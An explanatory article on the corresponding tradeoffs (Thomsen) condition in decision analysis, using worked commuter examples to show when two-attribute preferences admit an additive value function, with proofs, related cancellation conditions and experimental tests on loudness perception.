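# The corresponding tradeoffs (Thomsen) condition for additive two-attribute value functions

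## What does the condition ask of a person's preferences?

The corresponding tradeoffs condition is a requirement on preferences between options that differ in two respects, such as cost and travel time. It tests whether one can reproduce a person's preferences by giving each option one score for its cost and another for its travel time, adding the two scores, and ranking the options by their totals. The condition belongs to decision analysis, which breaks hard choices into parts a person can judge one at a time. *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993, first published in 1976), includes the condition in its treatment of choices whose consequences are known in advance. The book's manuscript circulated among researchers for comment as Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences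 and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent things like loudness or preference, has a closely related requirement called the Thomsen condition.

The usual way to compare options on several criteria is to add up their scores. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a 1998 study by Parnell and colleagues that compared 43 concepts for US Air Force systems by adding scores on 134 attributes. Adding scores assumes something about the preferences behind them, which is easy to forget because the practice is so common. The assumption is least obvious when there are only two attributes, and the corresponding tradeoffs condition states it for that case.

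### Value functions and independence

Suppose Maria is choosing a route to work based on two attributes, or measurable aspects, of each route: cost and travel time. So that more is better for both, let x, the level of attribute X, be the dollars she has left at the end of the week from a fixed travel allowance, and let y, the level of attribute Y, be the minutes a route saves her each day compared with the slowest one. The pair (10, 20) stands for a route that leaves her $10 a week and saves her 20 minutes a day.

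Maria can rule out some routes at once because another route is better on both attributes. Among the rest, she has to give up some of one attribute to get more of the other. Keeney and Raiffa ask how much of the first objective a person would sacrifice for a fixed improvement in the second. If Maria would pay at most $2 a week to save another 2.5 minutes a day, then keeping the money and saving the time are equally good to her. Decision analysts call this indifference and write it as ~.

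A value function v assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for equally good ones. Only the order of the numbers matters. As Smith and Dyer note, any increasing transformation of a value function represents the same preferences, so doubling or cubing all of Maria's numbers would not change her ranking of the routes.

An additive value function has the form

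v(x, y) = f(x) + g(y),

with one score for money and one for time. In this form, moving from $10 to $20 always adds f(20) − f(10) to the total, whether the route saves 5 minutes or 50. The scores f and g need not be straight lines. The second ten dollars may be worth much less than the first, but whatever they are worth, they are worth the same next to every level of y.

The best-known requirement for an additive value function is preferential independence, which means that preferences among levels of some attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates it, because the ranking of the wines depends on the dish. Maria satisfies it if she always prefers more money left over when the minutes saved are equal, and more minutes saved when the money is equal.

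Independence requires very little of a person's preferences when there are only two attributes. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) uses a shopping example to distinguish independence for a single attribute from independence for a group. Buyers typically want higher quality or greater quantity whatever the other attributes are, so independence for a single attribute is easy to satisfy. Independence for a group is stricter, because the tradeoffs within the group must stay the same when attributes outside it change. With three attributes, say cost, time and comfort, the tradeoff between cost and time must not vary with comfort, and this stricter requirement makes a separate tradeoffs test unnecessary. With two attributes, there is no third one to vary, so the only groups left to examine are cost alone and time alone.

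So for two attributes, independence constrains the direction of Maria's preferences but barely restricts the rates at which she exchanges money for time. On a graph with x on one axis and y on the other, her indifference curves (the lines joining options she finds equally good) could have any shape and spacing, and independence would hold as long as they sloped downward and more of each attribute was better. An additive function allows far fewer patterns. Cordone (2024), in *Decision Methods and Models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Milan, therefore treats independence for two attributes as necessary but not sufficient for additivity. Additivity also requires a condition on the exchange rates.

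### The four questions

In paraphrase, Keeney and Raiffa's test is to choose two levels of each attribute, x₁ and x₂ for money and y₁ and y₂ for time, and ask the person four questions about what a gain in time is worth.

1. Starting from (x₁, y₁), a gain of b in Y is just worth paying a in X.
2. Starting from (x₁, y₂), a gain of c in Y is just worth paying the same a.
3. Starting from (x₂, y₁), a gain of b in Y is just worth paying d.
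4. Starting from (x₂, y₂), how much of X is a gain of c in Y worth?

The corresponding tradeoffs condition holds if the fourth answer is d, for all starting points and all amounts that fit the first three answers. In symbols, the three indifferences

(x₁, y₁) ~ (x₁ − a, y₁ + b)
(x₁, y₂) ~ (x₁ − a, y₂ + c)
(x₂, y₁) ~ (x₂ − d, y₁ + b)

must always bring a fourth with them:

(x₂, y₂) ~ (x₂ − d, y₂ + c).

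Maria's first two answers match up two gains in time. When she has x₁ dollars left, she would pay a for b more minutes on top of y₁ and the same a for c more minutes on top of y₂, so the two gains are worth the same to her. The condition requires that they also be worth the same to her when she has x₂ dollars left. She may well pay a different price d then, probably a higher one if she has more money to spare. The price d can differ from a by any amount, but it must be the same for both gains.

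The condition therefore allows Maria's exchange rate between money and time to vary. She can be willing to pay more for a minute when she has more money left, and less when she already saves more minutes.

Suppose Maria's preferences follow the value function v = xy, where x is money in dollars and y is time in minutes. The two money levels are $10 and $20, and the two time levels are 10 and 20 minutes. From (10, 10), she would pay $2 for a gain of 2.5 minutes, because 10 × 10 = 8 × 12.5 = 100. From (10, 20), she would need a gain of 5 minutes to pay the same $2, because 10 × 20 = 8 × 25 = 200. From (20, 10), she would pay $4 for a gain of 2.5 minutes, because 20 × 10 = 16 × 12.5 = 200. In the notation of the test, a = 2, b = 2.5, c = 5 and d = 4.

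Her fourth answer, the amount she would pay from (20, 20) for a gain of 5 minutes, is $4, as the condition requires. Paying $4 takes her to (16, 25), and both points have a value of 400.

These four numbers follow from v = xy. If Maria pays a fifth of her money, she always needs a quarter more minutes to compensate, because 4/5 × 5/4 = 1. Each of the four exchanges has these proportions. The same reasoning works for any fraction, so her preferences satisfy the condition at every starting point and for every amount she can afford.

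This may look odd, because xy is not a sum. When a route saves 10 minutes, ten more dollars raise v by 100; when it saves 20 minutes, they raise v by 200. Someone who looked only at the formula might conclude that money and time interact and that separate scores are out of the question. But the logarithm is an increasing function, so ln v ranks the routes exactly as v does, and

ln v = ln x + ln y.

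This is an additive value function with f(x) = ln x and g(y) = ln y. On the logarithmic scale, each of the four exchanges gives up about 0.223 of the money score and gains about 0.223 of the time score. Any formula that multiplies a positive score for one attribute by a positive score for the other can be made additive in the same way, by taking logarithms. Smith and Dyer do this for a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, a power of its length, and a positive function of yearly consumption. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing how the person ranks lives.

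The condition therefore depends only on the person's ranking of the options, not on the formula used to express it. All four questions are about which options are equally good, and the answers are the same for every value function that represents the same preferences.

### Why every additive value function passes

Maria's preferences pass the test and have an additive value function. The two facts are connected, and one direction of the connection takes three lines of algebra. Suppose that some additive function f(x) + g(y) represents a person's preferences. Indifferent options have equal totals, so the first three answers say

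f(x₁) − f(x₁ − a) = g(y₁ + b) − g(y₁)
f(x₁) − f(x₁ − a) = g(y₂ + c) − g(y₂)
f(x₂) − f(x₂ − d) = g(y₁ + b) − g(y₁).

The first two lines imply that the two gains in time add the same amount to the score, and the third implies that giving up d from x₂ subtracts that amount. So f(x₂) − f(x₂ − d) = g(y₂ + c) − g(y₂). Rearranging gives f(x₂) + g(y₂) = f(x₂ − d) + g(y₂ + c), which is the fourth indifference.

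The argument depends only on each gain in time having one score, which does not change with the amount of money it is paired with. It therefore holds for f and g of any shape, whether or not they are smooth or show diminishing returns, and for amounts of any size. The converse, that preferences which pass the test and satisfy independence have an additive value function, is harder to prove and needs some further assumptions about the attributes.

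The easy direction alone implies that if a person's true answers break the pattern even once, no additive value function fits that person's preferences.

### A ranking that fails

Tom, another commuter, faces the same routes and measures them in the same way, but his preferences follow v = y(x + y). For positive x and y, v increases in both x and y, so he always prefers more money and more time. Both rankings are therefore stable, and preferential independence holds.

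Now put the four questions to him, with money levels of $16 and $30 and time levels of 5 and 16.5 minutes.

| Start | Gain in minutes | Price he will just pay | Option after the exchange | Value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 5) | 2 | $8 | (8, 7) | 105 |
| (16, 16.5) | 3 | $8 | (8, 19.5) | 536.25 |
| (30, 5) | 2 | $12 | (18, 7) | 175 |
| (30, 16.5) | 3 | about $10.15 | (19.85, 19.5) | 767.25 |

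With $16 left, Tom would pay $8 for either the 2-minute gain or the 3-minute gain. With $30 left, he would pay $12 for the 2-minute gain but only about $10.15 for the 3-minute gain. The condition requires him to pay $12 for each. If he paid $12 for the 3-minute gain, he would end up at (18, 19.5), which has value 731.25 and is clearly worse for him than staying where he was.

An analyst who overlooked this could give Tom bad advice. Suppose the analyst fits an additive function to Tom's first three answers, which is possible, and uses it to compare the routes (30, 16.5) and (19, 19.5). The second route costs $11 more and saves 3 more minutes. Under the additive function those minutes are worth $12, so the second route ranks higher. But Tom's own values are 767.25 for the first route and 750.75 for the second, so he prefers the first.

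No increasing transformation, including the logarithm, makes v = y(x + y) additive. If one did, Tom's preferences would have an additive value function and his fourth answer would have to be 12, which it is not. Taking the logarithm gives ln v = ln y + ln(x + y), where the second term still depends on both money and time.

The contrast between Maria and Tom also shows up in very small exchanges. The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one attribute that just compensates for a very small loss of the other, per unit lost, at a given point. Here it is the number of minutes a person wants for each dollar given up. Cordone states the condition in terms of this rate. Writing λ(x, y) for the rate at the point (x, y), the requirement is

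λ(x₁, y₁) · λ(x₂, y₂) = λ(x₁, y₂) · λ(x₂, y₁).

For smooth preferences this follows from the four questions. When the amounts are very small, the rates at the four points are close to b/a at (x₁, y₁), c/a at (x₁, y₂), b/d at (x₂, y₁) and, if the condition holds, c/d at (x₂, y₂). Both sides of the equation then come to bc/(ad).

Cordone also rearranges the equation to show that moving from x₁ to x₂ must change the rate by the same factor at every level of y. The notes illustrate this with the value function x²y³, a Cobb–Douglas function, which is a product of powers. Its rate is (2/3)(y/x), so doubling x halves the rate at every level of y, and the condition holds. Maria's rate, y/x, behaves the same way. At 10 minutes saved, she wants 1 minute per dollar when she has $10 and half a minute when she has $20. At 20 minutes saved, she wants 2 minutes per dollar when she has $10 and 1 minute when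 she has $20.

When Tom has x dollars left and the route saves y minutes, he wants y/(x + 2y) minutes per dollar. If his remaining money goes from $16 to $30, this rate falls by 35 per cent when the route saves 5 minutes, but by only 22 per cent when it saves 16.5. The extra money makes him more willing to pay for time in both cases, but how much more depends on how much time he already saves.

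## Why does the condition make an additive value function possible?

We still have to show the harder direction, that independent preferences passing the four-question test have an additive value function. The proof is shortest for smooth preferences, where the two scores can be written as integrals.

### Smooth preferences

In terms of the marginal rate of substitution λ, the condition was

λ(x₁, y₁) · λ(x₂, y₂) = λ(x₁, y₂) · λ(x₂, y₁).

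Replace x₂ and y₂ by fixed levels x₀ and y₀, and let the other two levels vary. Then

λ(x, y) = λ(x, y₀) · λ(x₀, y) / λ(x₀, y₀).

The factor λ(x, y₀) depends only on money, and the rest depends only on time. So λ(x, y) = P(x)/Q(y), where P(x) = λ(x, y₀) and Q(y) = λ(x₀, y₀)/λ(x₀, y).

An indifference curve has slope −λ, so it solves

P(x) dx + Q(y) dy = 0.

Each term contains only one variable, so we can integrate the two separately. Let f be the integral of P and g the integral of Q. Then f(x) + g(y) is constant along every indifference curve. Because P and Q are positive, f and g are increasing, and better curves have higher totals. So f(x) + g(y) is an additive value function.

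Maria's rate is y/x. With x₀ = y₀ = 10, this gives P(x) = 10/x and Q(y) = 10/y, which integrate to 10 ln x and 10 ln y. These are ten times the earlier logarithmic scores. Tom's rate, y/(x + 2y), does not factor into a money part and a time part, so there are no separate functions to integrate.

Cordone points out that the condition is global, since it relates points that may be far apart. The proof relies on this, because the same P has to work at every level of time.

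### Counting equal steps

The result holds even if preferences are not smooth. The general proof uses only judgements that two options are equally good, and it finds the scores by counting. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to these methods for decisions with several criteria, compares the procedure to measuring length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. Here a fixed step in money is the rod for measuring time, and vice versa.

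Maria starts at $5 and 5 minutes, and the step from $5 to $10 is the standard. She is indifferent between (10, 5) and (5, 10), between (10, 10) and (5, 20), and between (10, 20) and (5, 40). The time levels 5, 10, 20 and 40 therefore form a standard sequence, because each step between them is worth the step from $5 to $10. The step from 5 to 10 minutes can then be used to measure money. Since she is also indifferent between (20, 5) and (10, 10), and between (40, 5) and (20, 10), the money levels 5, 10, 20 and 40 form a standard sequence too.

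We number the levels of each attribute 0, 1, 2 and 3, and write [2, 1] for the option with money level 2 and time level 1, which is $20 and 10 minutes. The natural score for a level is its number. These scores work only if options with the same total score are equally good.

- For a sum of 1, [1, 0] ~ [0, 1] by construction.
- For a sum of 2, the construction makes both [2, 0] and [0, 2] indifferent to [1, 1], so transitivity makes all three equally good.
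- For a sum of 3, the construction gives [3, 0] ~ [2, 1] and [0, 3] ~ [1, 2]. Nothing so far connects these two pairs. The missing link is [2, 1] ~ [1, 2].

Maria's preferences include the missing link, because 20 × 10 = 10 × 20. Tom's preferences lack it, although they are transitive and independent. With his value function y(x + y), the same construction can start at $9 and 2 minutes and produce money levels of $9, $24 and $54 and time levels of 2, 4 and 7 minutes. The options (24, 2) and (9, 4) both have value 52, and (54, 2), (24, 4) and (9, 7) all have value 112. But Tom prefers (54, 4), which has value 232, to (24, 7), which has value 217, even though both are three steps from the start.

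The corresponding tradeoffs condition supplies the link, and it does so for the whole grid at once. Compare the gain in time from level 0 to level 1 with the gain from level j to level j + 1. For someone at money level 1, each gain is worth dropping to money level 0, by construction. For someone at money level k + 1, the gain from 0 to 1 is worth dropping to money level k, again by construction. The condition then requires the gain from j to j + 1 to be worth the same drop:

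[k + 1, j] ~ [k, j + 1].

With k = j = 1, this is the missing indifference. Other values of k and j give the indifferences between the remaining neighbours with equal sums, so all options with the same sum are equally good. A larger sum is better, since [n + 1, 0] has more money than [n, 0] and the same time. The sum of the level numbers is therefore an additive value function on the grid.

Bouyssou and Pirlot fill the gap with the Thomsen condition instead. For money levels p, q and r and time levels s, t and u, it says that

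(p, s) ~ (q, t) and (q, u) ~ (r, s) imply (p, u) ~ (r, t).

Across the two premises, the levels q and s each appear once on the left and once on the right, so they cancel. For Maria, (10, 24) ~ (20, 12) and (20, 36) ~ (30, 24), so the condition requires (10, 36) ~ (30, 12). Both of these pairs have value 360. On the grid, the premises [2, 0] ~ [0, 2] and [0, 1] ~ [1, 0] give [2, 1] ~ [1, 2].

A grid scores only the levels on it. We score the levels in between by repeating the construction with smaller and smaller steps. The scores f and g are the limits of this process.

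### The full theorem

The construction needs enough levels to choose from and must be able to reach every level by counting. Bouyssou and Pirlot include both requirements in their statement of the result. When each attribute matters to the person and restricted solvability holds for both, the preferences have an additive value function if and only if they form a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition.

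Restricted solvability is the assumption that if one level of an attribute makes an option better than a target and another level makes it worse, some level makes it exactly as good. This makes it possible to find the next level of the grid. Unrestricted solvability is a stronger assumption that requires an exact match for every target. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a firm that judges projects by their profit and their effect on its public image. The firm might decide that no profit could make investing in the cocaine market as good as an ordinary software project, which would violate unrestricted solvability but not restricted solvability.

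Under the Archimedean condition, no standard sequence can have infinitely many steps between two fixed levels. Without it, some level might lie beyond every step of a sequence, so counting steps would never give that level a finite score.

The theorem also says how much freedom is left in the scores. If f and g are one pair that works, and F and G are another, then

F(x) = αf(x) + β₁ and G(y) = αg(y) + β₂, with α > 0.

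The zero points β₁ and β₂ can differ, but the unit α must be the same for both attributes. In the grid construction, the starting option fixes the zero points, the first step fixes the unit, and the answers about indifference determine everything else.

Many proofs assume continuity instead of solvability. Wakker (1988) compares the two assumptions in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. If the levels of each attribute form a connected range, such as an interval, then continuous and independent preferences satisfy both restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition. Assuming solvability also covers some attributes with gaps, such as those whose levels are the rational numbers. It doesn't sacrifice a continuous value function, because Wakker proves that when preferences are continuous on connected ranges and at least two attributes matter, any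 additive value function for them is continuous too.

Both routes assume that the person can compare every combination of levels. When some combinations are missing, grids that work in small regions may not combine into one grid for the whole domain. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, give examples in which preferences are additive near every point but have no additive value function overall. They show that, on an open domain, preferences that are additive near every point do have an overall additive value function if the domain, every horizontal and vertical slice of it, and every indifference curve are each in one piece.

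### Related conditions and their origins

Several conditions can fill the gap in the grid. Geometers call the four-question test, stated for finite amounts, the Reidemeister condition. In the table, p, q, r and m are money levels; s, t, u and w are time levels; and ≽ means "at least as good as".

| Condition | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Reidemeister (four questions) | (p, s) ~ (q, t), (p, u) ~ (q, w) and (r, s) ~ (m, t) | (r, u) ~ (m, w) |
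| Thomsen | (p, s) ~ (q, t) and (q, u) ~ (r, s) | (p, u) ~ (r, t) |
| Hexagon | [1, 0] ~ [0, 1] and [2, 0] ~ [1, 1] ~ [0, 2] | [2, 1] ~ [1, 2] |
| Double cancellation | (p, s) ≽ (q, t) and (q, u) ≽ (r, s) | (p, u) ≽ (r, t) |

The hexagon condition requires the missing indifference to hold for any levels that fit the pattern. The Reidemeister and Thomsen conditions each guarantee this indifference, so each implies the hexagon condition. Double cancellation implies the Thomsen condition because an indifference is a weak preference in both directions, and applying double cancellation in each direction gives the indifference that the Thomsen condition requires.

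The Thomsen condition also implies the Reidemeister condition, provided that two extra levels exist. Start from the three Reidemeister premises, and choose a time level e with (p, e) ~ (r, s) and a money level h with (h, s) ~ (p, u). Then apply the Thomsen condition three times:

1. (m, t) ~ (p, e) and (p, s) ~ (q, t) imply (m, s) ~ (q, e).
2. (r, s) ~ (p, e) and (p, u) ~ (h, s) imply (r, u) ~ (h, e).
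3. (m, s) ~ (q, e) and (q, w) ~ (h, s) imply (m, w) ~ (h, e).

Both (r, u) and (m, w) are indifferent to (h, e), so they are indifferent to each other, as the Reidemeister condition requires.

In *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, Root and Sadler (2026) call the hexagon condition the weakest one they know of for two attributes. They quote a 1989 theorem of Wakker's, which assumes that preferences over two connected attributes are continuous and independent and that both attributes matter. Under these assumptions, preferences that satisfy the hexagon condition have an additive value function. Preferences with an additive value function satisfy all four conditions, so under the same assumptions the four are equivalent, and any one of them guarantees an additive value function.

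Wakker's 1988 paper proves a similar equivalence for triple cancellation, a version of the four-question test with weak preferences. Suppose that a step in money is worth no more than one gain in time and at least as much as another. If a second money step is worth at least the first gain, it must also be worth at least the second. This version does not need independence as a separate assumption. When the first money step and both gains in time are zero, the condition implies that someone who prefers one money level to another at one time level prefers it at every time level. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, describes the condition as a ban on contradictory tradeoffs.

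The mathematics began in geometry. The vertical lines of equal money, the horizontal lines of equal time and the indifference curves form three families of curves. If an additive value function exists, replacing x by f(x) and y by g(y) stretches the axes so that the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), published in a book the following year, Debreu applied a theorem about when three such families can be straightened in this way. He credits the theorem first to Thomsen, who assumed differentiability, and then to Blaschke, who proved the general form. Luce and Tukey (1964) used algebra instead, with solvability in place of continuity.

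### Three or more attributes

When there are three attributes and all of them matter, independence for groups of attributes makes the extra condition unnecessary, because the third attribute can be used to compare steps in the other two.

Suppose Maria also cares about comfort. Choose comfort levels z and z′ such that the improvement from z to z′ is worth exactly the money step from p to q in the Reidemeister premises. By independence, this holds at every level of time. Under the premises, the gains in time from s to t and from u to w are each worth that same money step. So each gain is worth the comfort step, and by independence this holds at every level of money.

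The last premise is that the money step from r to m is worth the gain from s to t. The money step is therefore also worth the comfort step, and so it is worth the gain from u to w, which is the conclusion the Reidemeister condition requires. The argument works because the value of the comfort step in either time or money cannot depend on the other.

We need solvability to find z and z′. If the range of comfort is too small to match a large step in money, we have to compare smaller steps. Vogt (1996), in *On the Order–Completion of Additive Conjoint Structures*, states the general result that independence, restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition imply the Thomsen condition for every pair of attributes when there are three or more attributes and all of them matter. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore leave the Thomsen condition out of their theorem for this case.

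Without solvability, preferences over three attributes can satisfy independence and still have no additive value function. In an example from Wakker's 1988 paper, all three attributes matter, but the person notices only whether each level is negative, zero or positive. The person is indifferent between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The Thomsen condition for the first two attributes then requires indifference between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The person strictly prefers (1, 0, 0), so no additive value function fits these preferences.

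### When levels are few

Solvability also fails when each attribute has only a few levels, and then there may be no cases to which the Thomsen condition applies. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options, arranged here by money and time, with 1 for the best.

| | High time saving | Middle time saving | Low time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High money** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Middle money** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
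| **Low money** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

More of either attribute is always better, so independence holds. There are no ties between different options, so the Thomsen condition holds trivially, and so does the four-question test. Yet no additive value function fits. Write each option with money first. The ranking puts (low, middle) above (middle, low), and (middle, high) above (high, middle). If the scores were additive, then

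f(low) + g(middle) > f(middle) + g(low)
f(middle) + g(high) > f(high) + g(middle).

Adding these and cancelling the middle scores gives f(low) + g(high) > f(high) + g(low). But the ranking puts (high, low) fourth and (low, high) sixth. Double cancellation rules out this ranking because it applies to preferences as well as indifferences.

Double cancellation does not guarantee an additive value function on larger finite sets. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a series of cancellation conditions, one for each number m of comparisons. The condition for m applies to any m comparisons in which every level appears equally often on the left and on the right. The left-hand options cannot be at least as good in every comparison and strictly better in one, because an additive value function would give both sides the same total. A complete ranking of a finite set has an additive value function if and only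 if it satisfies these conditions for every m. For sets of a given size, the conditions up to some m are enough, but no single m is enough for finite sets of every size.

Many real decisions involve some attributes that vary continuously and others that have only a few levels. When someone chooses an office, for instance, rent can take almost any value, but the services offered may come in three grades. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that independence and the Thomsen condition together guarantee an additive value function only if at least two attributes are solvable, and that independence alone does so only if at least three are.

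Rent and services do not meet the solvability requirement because only rent is solvable. *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* shows that when only one of two attributes is solvable, cancellation conditions of every order are generally needed. It also identifies a special case in which independence alone is enough, although the resulting scores are not unique up to zero points and a common unit.

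## How is the condition checked, and do people's judgements satisfy it?

An analyst checks the condition by asking a person the four questions, then repeating them at other levels of the attributes. People's answers contain errors, so the hard part is telling a true violation from a mistake.

### The interview

With Maria, the interview could go as follows.

1. Confirm the ranking on each attribute. Ask whether she prefers more money left when the minutes saved are equal, at low, middle and high levels of time saved, and ask the matching questions about time. If the direction of her preference changes, independence fails and there is no need to go on.
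2. Choose two levels of each attribute, x₁ and x₂ for money and y₁ and y₂ for time, near the ends of the range that her real options cover. These give four starting points.
3. Fix the payment a. It should be large enough for her to care about and small enough for her to afford at x₁.
4. Ask the first three questions to find the time gains b and c and the price d.
5. Ask the fourth question. Don't show her d, and put some unrelated questions in between, because someone who remembers d may simply repeat it.
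6. Compare the fourth answer with d, then repeat the test with other levels and another payment.

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to name an exact amount. To find b, the analyst can ask Maria to choose between (10, 10) and (8, 15), then between (10, 10) and (8, 11), and keep narrowing the range until she can't decide. Hübner and Ellermeier (1993), in *Additivity of loudness across critical bands*, used a computerised version of this method to find equally loud sounds. They randomly interleaved four series of choices, and they regard the method as less prone to bias than letting people adjust a sound.

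Ericson and Noor (2022), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, point out that when questions are chained, so that one answer determines the next question, a participant playing for real rewards may gain by misstating the first answer. In the four-question test, someone who exaggerates b gets a better offer in the third question.

### Why the points should lie far apart

A test on nearby points can miss a real violation. For smooth preferences, we can measure the violation with the marginal rate of substitution λ:

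D = ln λ(x₁, y₁) + ln λ(x₂, y₂) − ln λ(x₁, y₂) − ln λ(x₂, y₁).

The condition requires D to be zero. When the payments are small, D is roughly the proportional gap between d and the fourth answer. D also equals the integral of ∂² ln λ/∂x∂y over the rectangle formed by the four points. If this derivative is roughly constant, D grows in proportion to the rectangle's area, so halving both of its sides cuts D to about a quarter.

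Tom's preferences violate the condition, but the violation is harder to detect when the levels are close together. With money levels of $16 and $30 and time levels of 5 and 16.5 minutes, his last two answers were $12 and about $10.15. If the analyst had instead used $16 and $18, and 5 and 7 minutes, with the same $8 payment, Tom would have paid about $8.57 for the first gain and about $8.50 for the second. Few people could report their preferences precisely enough to reveal a gap of less than ten cents.

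Testing one large rectangle isn't enough either, because the derivative can be positive in one part of the range and negative in another, and these can cancel. Repeating the test on parts of the range guards against this.

### How errors affect the answers

Suppose Maria's preferences follow v = xy, but she reports c as 5.5 minutes instead of 5. The analyst then asks what she would pay from (20, 20) for 5.5 more minutes. She accurately answers about $4.31, because 15.69 × 25.5 is about 400, the value of (20, 20). Her answer for d was $4. Her preferences satisfy the condition exactly, but a 10 per cent error in one answer has produced an 8 per cent gap between the two dollar amounts.

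If all four of her answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the gap between the last two has a standard deviation of about 72 cents. With the same errors, Tom's gap has a standard deviation of about $2, which is larger than his true violation of $1.85. One round of questions would therefore not reliably distinguish him from someone with additive preferences. The analyst would need to average about five full rounds before the violation was twice the standard error.

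Some errors are systematic. People give extra weight to the attribute in which they state their answer, an effect psychologists call scale compatibility. Maria therefore asks for too few minutes when she answers in minutes and offers too little money when she answers in dollars.

This bias cancels out of the four-question test if the extra weight is constant. Suppose Maria multiplies the score of the answering attribute by k. Her first two answers then satisfy

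f(x₁) − f(x₁ − a) = k[g(y₁ + b) − g(y₁)] = k[g(y₂ + c) − g(y₂)].

Both gains are too small, but they are still worth the same to her. The last two answers are both in dollars, so they are too low by the same amount and are still equal. With k = 1.1, she reports b as 2.25 minutes and c as 4.5 minutes, and then offers about $3.37 in answer to each of the last two questions.

The bias doesn't cancel if the analyst reverses the fourth question and asks how many minutes would justify paying $3.37 from (20, 20). The condition requires the answer to be 4.5 minutes, but Maria would say about 3.65, so the analyst would find a violation caused entirely by the wording.

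### What size of mismatch counts?

The theory assumes exact answers, so any mismatch would count as a violation. Hübner and Ellermeier object that this leaves no criterion for how many violations to tolerate. They use Falmagne's 1976 method, which treats each answer as a random quantity. The experimenter repeats every question many times and tests whether the two final sets of answers differ by more than their scatter explains. Karabatsos (2005) proposes a Bayesian framework for testing exact conditions, including the Thomsen condition, on variable data.

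A statistical test isn't enough on its own. If the answers vary widely, even a large violation may go undetected, and with enough repetitions a trivial one will be statistically significant. In a decision, the analyst also needs to know whether the mismatch could change the ranking of the options. An error of 50 cents in the value of a time saving doesn't matter if the best route leads by the equivalent of $5, but it could matter a great deal if two routes are nearly tied.

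### Tests on loudness and brightness

Most experiments on these conditions concern perception. In a typical one, a listener hears a tone in each ear. The two intensities replace money and time, and "equally loud" replaces "equally good".

Psychologists first focused on double cancellation, the version of the Thomsen condition with weak preferences, which is hard to test efficiently. With three levels of each attribute, there are 36 ways to assign levels to the condition. Independence guarantees 30 of them, and the other six either all hold or all fail, so checking all 36 provides only one test beyond independence.

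The Thomsen condition avoids this redundancy but has a different statistical problem, which Luce and Steingrimsson address in *Theory and tests of the conjoint commutativity axiom for additive conjoint measurement* (2011). A listener makes one match, uses the result to make a second, and then makes a separate third match. The condition requires the second and third results to agree, but the second contains the errors of two matches and the third only one. A listener who always sets the adjustable sound slightly too loud will therefore seem to violate the condition even if loudness is additive. Luce and Steingrimsson (2013) report in *Empirical and Theoretical Studies of Psychophysical Phenomena* that such biases are common and that people who match one sound to another usually don't reproduce its physical intensity.

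Their solution is conjoint commutativity, a rule that Falmagne had proposed in 1976. For money and time, suppose Maria has $20 and pays what a rise from 10 to 12.5 minutes is worth to her. She then pays what a rise from 20 to 40 minutes is worth to her when she has only the remaining money. The rule requires her to end with the same amount if she starts again at $20 and takes the two rises in the opposite order. Maria satisfies it, going from $20 to $16 to $8 in one order and from $20 to $10 to $8 in the other. Tom violates it. Starting at $30, with rises from 5 to 7 minutes and from 16.5 to 19.5 minutes, he ends at about $9.69 in one order and $10.75 in the other.

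Each final amount depends on two matches, so a constant bias affects both amounts equally. The same is true of the four-question test, where d depends on b and the fourth answer depends on c. Luce and Steingrimsson prove that conjoint commutativity is equivalent to the Thomsen condition under the usual background assumptions. Their data supported it for loudness and brightness, and Steingrimsson later found support for perceived contrast.

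Earlier experiments on loudness gave conflicting results. Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt tested two people in 1972 and concluded that loudness adds across the two ears. Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, pointed out that the test required 2,592 comparisons, but the experimenters had collected only 450 and filled in the rest by assuming that a more intense pair sounds louder. The filled-in comparisons alone satisfied double cancellation wherever it applied, so the collected comparisons had little chance of producing a different result.

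Gigerenzer and Strube tested 12 listeners, including themselves, at two frequencies and two overall levels of intensity, with 836 trials per listener. They made the difference in intensity between the two ears large because they suspected that earlier work had missed violations by using narrow ranges. They tested commutativity and a cancellation condition equivalent to the Thomsen condition. At least one of the two failed in 33 of 48 cases. Cancellation failed in 18 cases and commutativity in 28, so unequal numbers of matches can't explain all the failures. Gigerenzer and Strube suggest that the failures occur because a much louder tone in one ear suppresses the tone in the other.

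*Global Psychophysical Judgments of Intensity* (Luce and Steingrimsson, 2005) reports a more favourable result from a direct test of the Thomsen condition. Twelve listeners took two tests each, and 5 of the 24 tests rejected the condition at the 5 per cent level. Chance would produce about one rejection, so the result doesn't fully support the condition. But only one of the five rejections came from the set of tones whose relative intensities copied those of Gigerenzer and Strube. The listeners heard that set second, so practice may have helped. The frequency was also different.

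The evidence is just as mixed for two tones of different pitch heard together. In 1988, Schneider found violations in fewer than 5 per cent of tests. Hübner and Ellermeier used tones of 2 and 5 kilohertz and found significant violations for four of six listeners, with an average discrepancy of 1.44 decibels. To check for bias, they ran a second experiment with tones of 2 and 3 kilohertz, in which listeners adjusted the lower tone in some sessions and the higher tone in others. A simple bias towards the adjustable tone should have produced the same pattern both times, but the direction of the discrepancy reversed. They think the lower tone partly masks the higher one.

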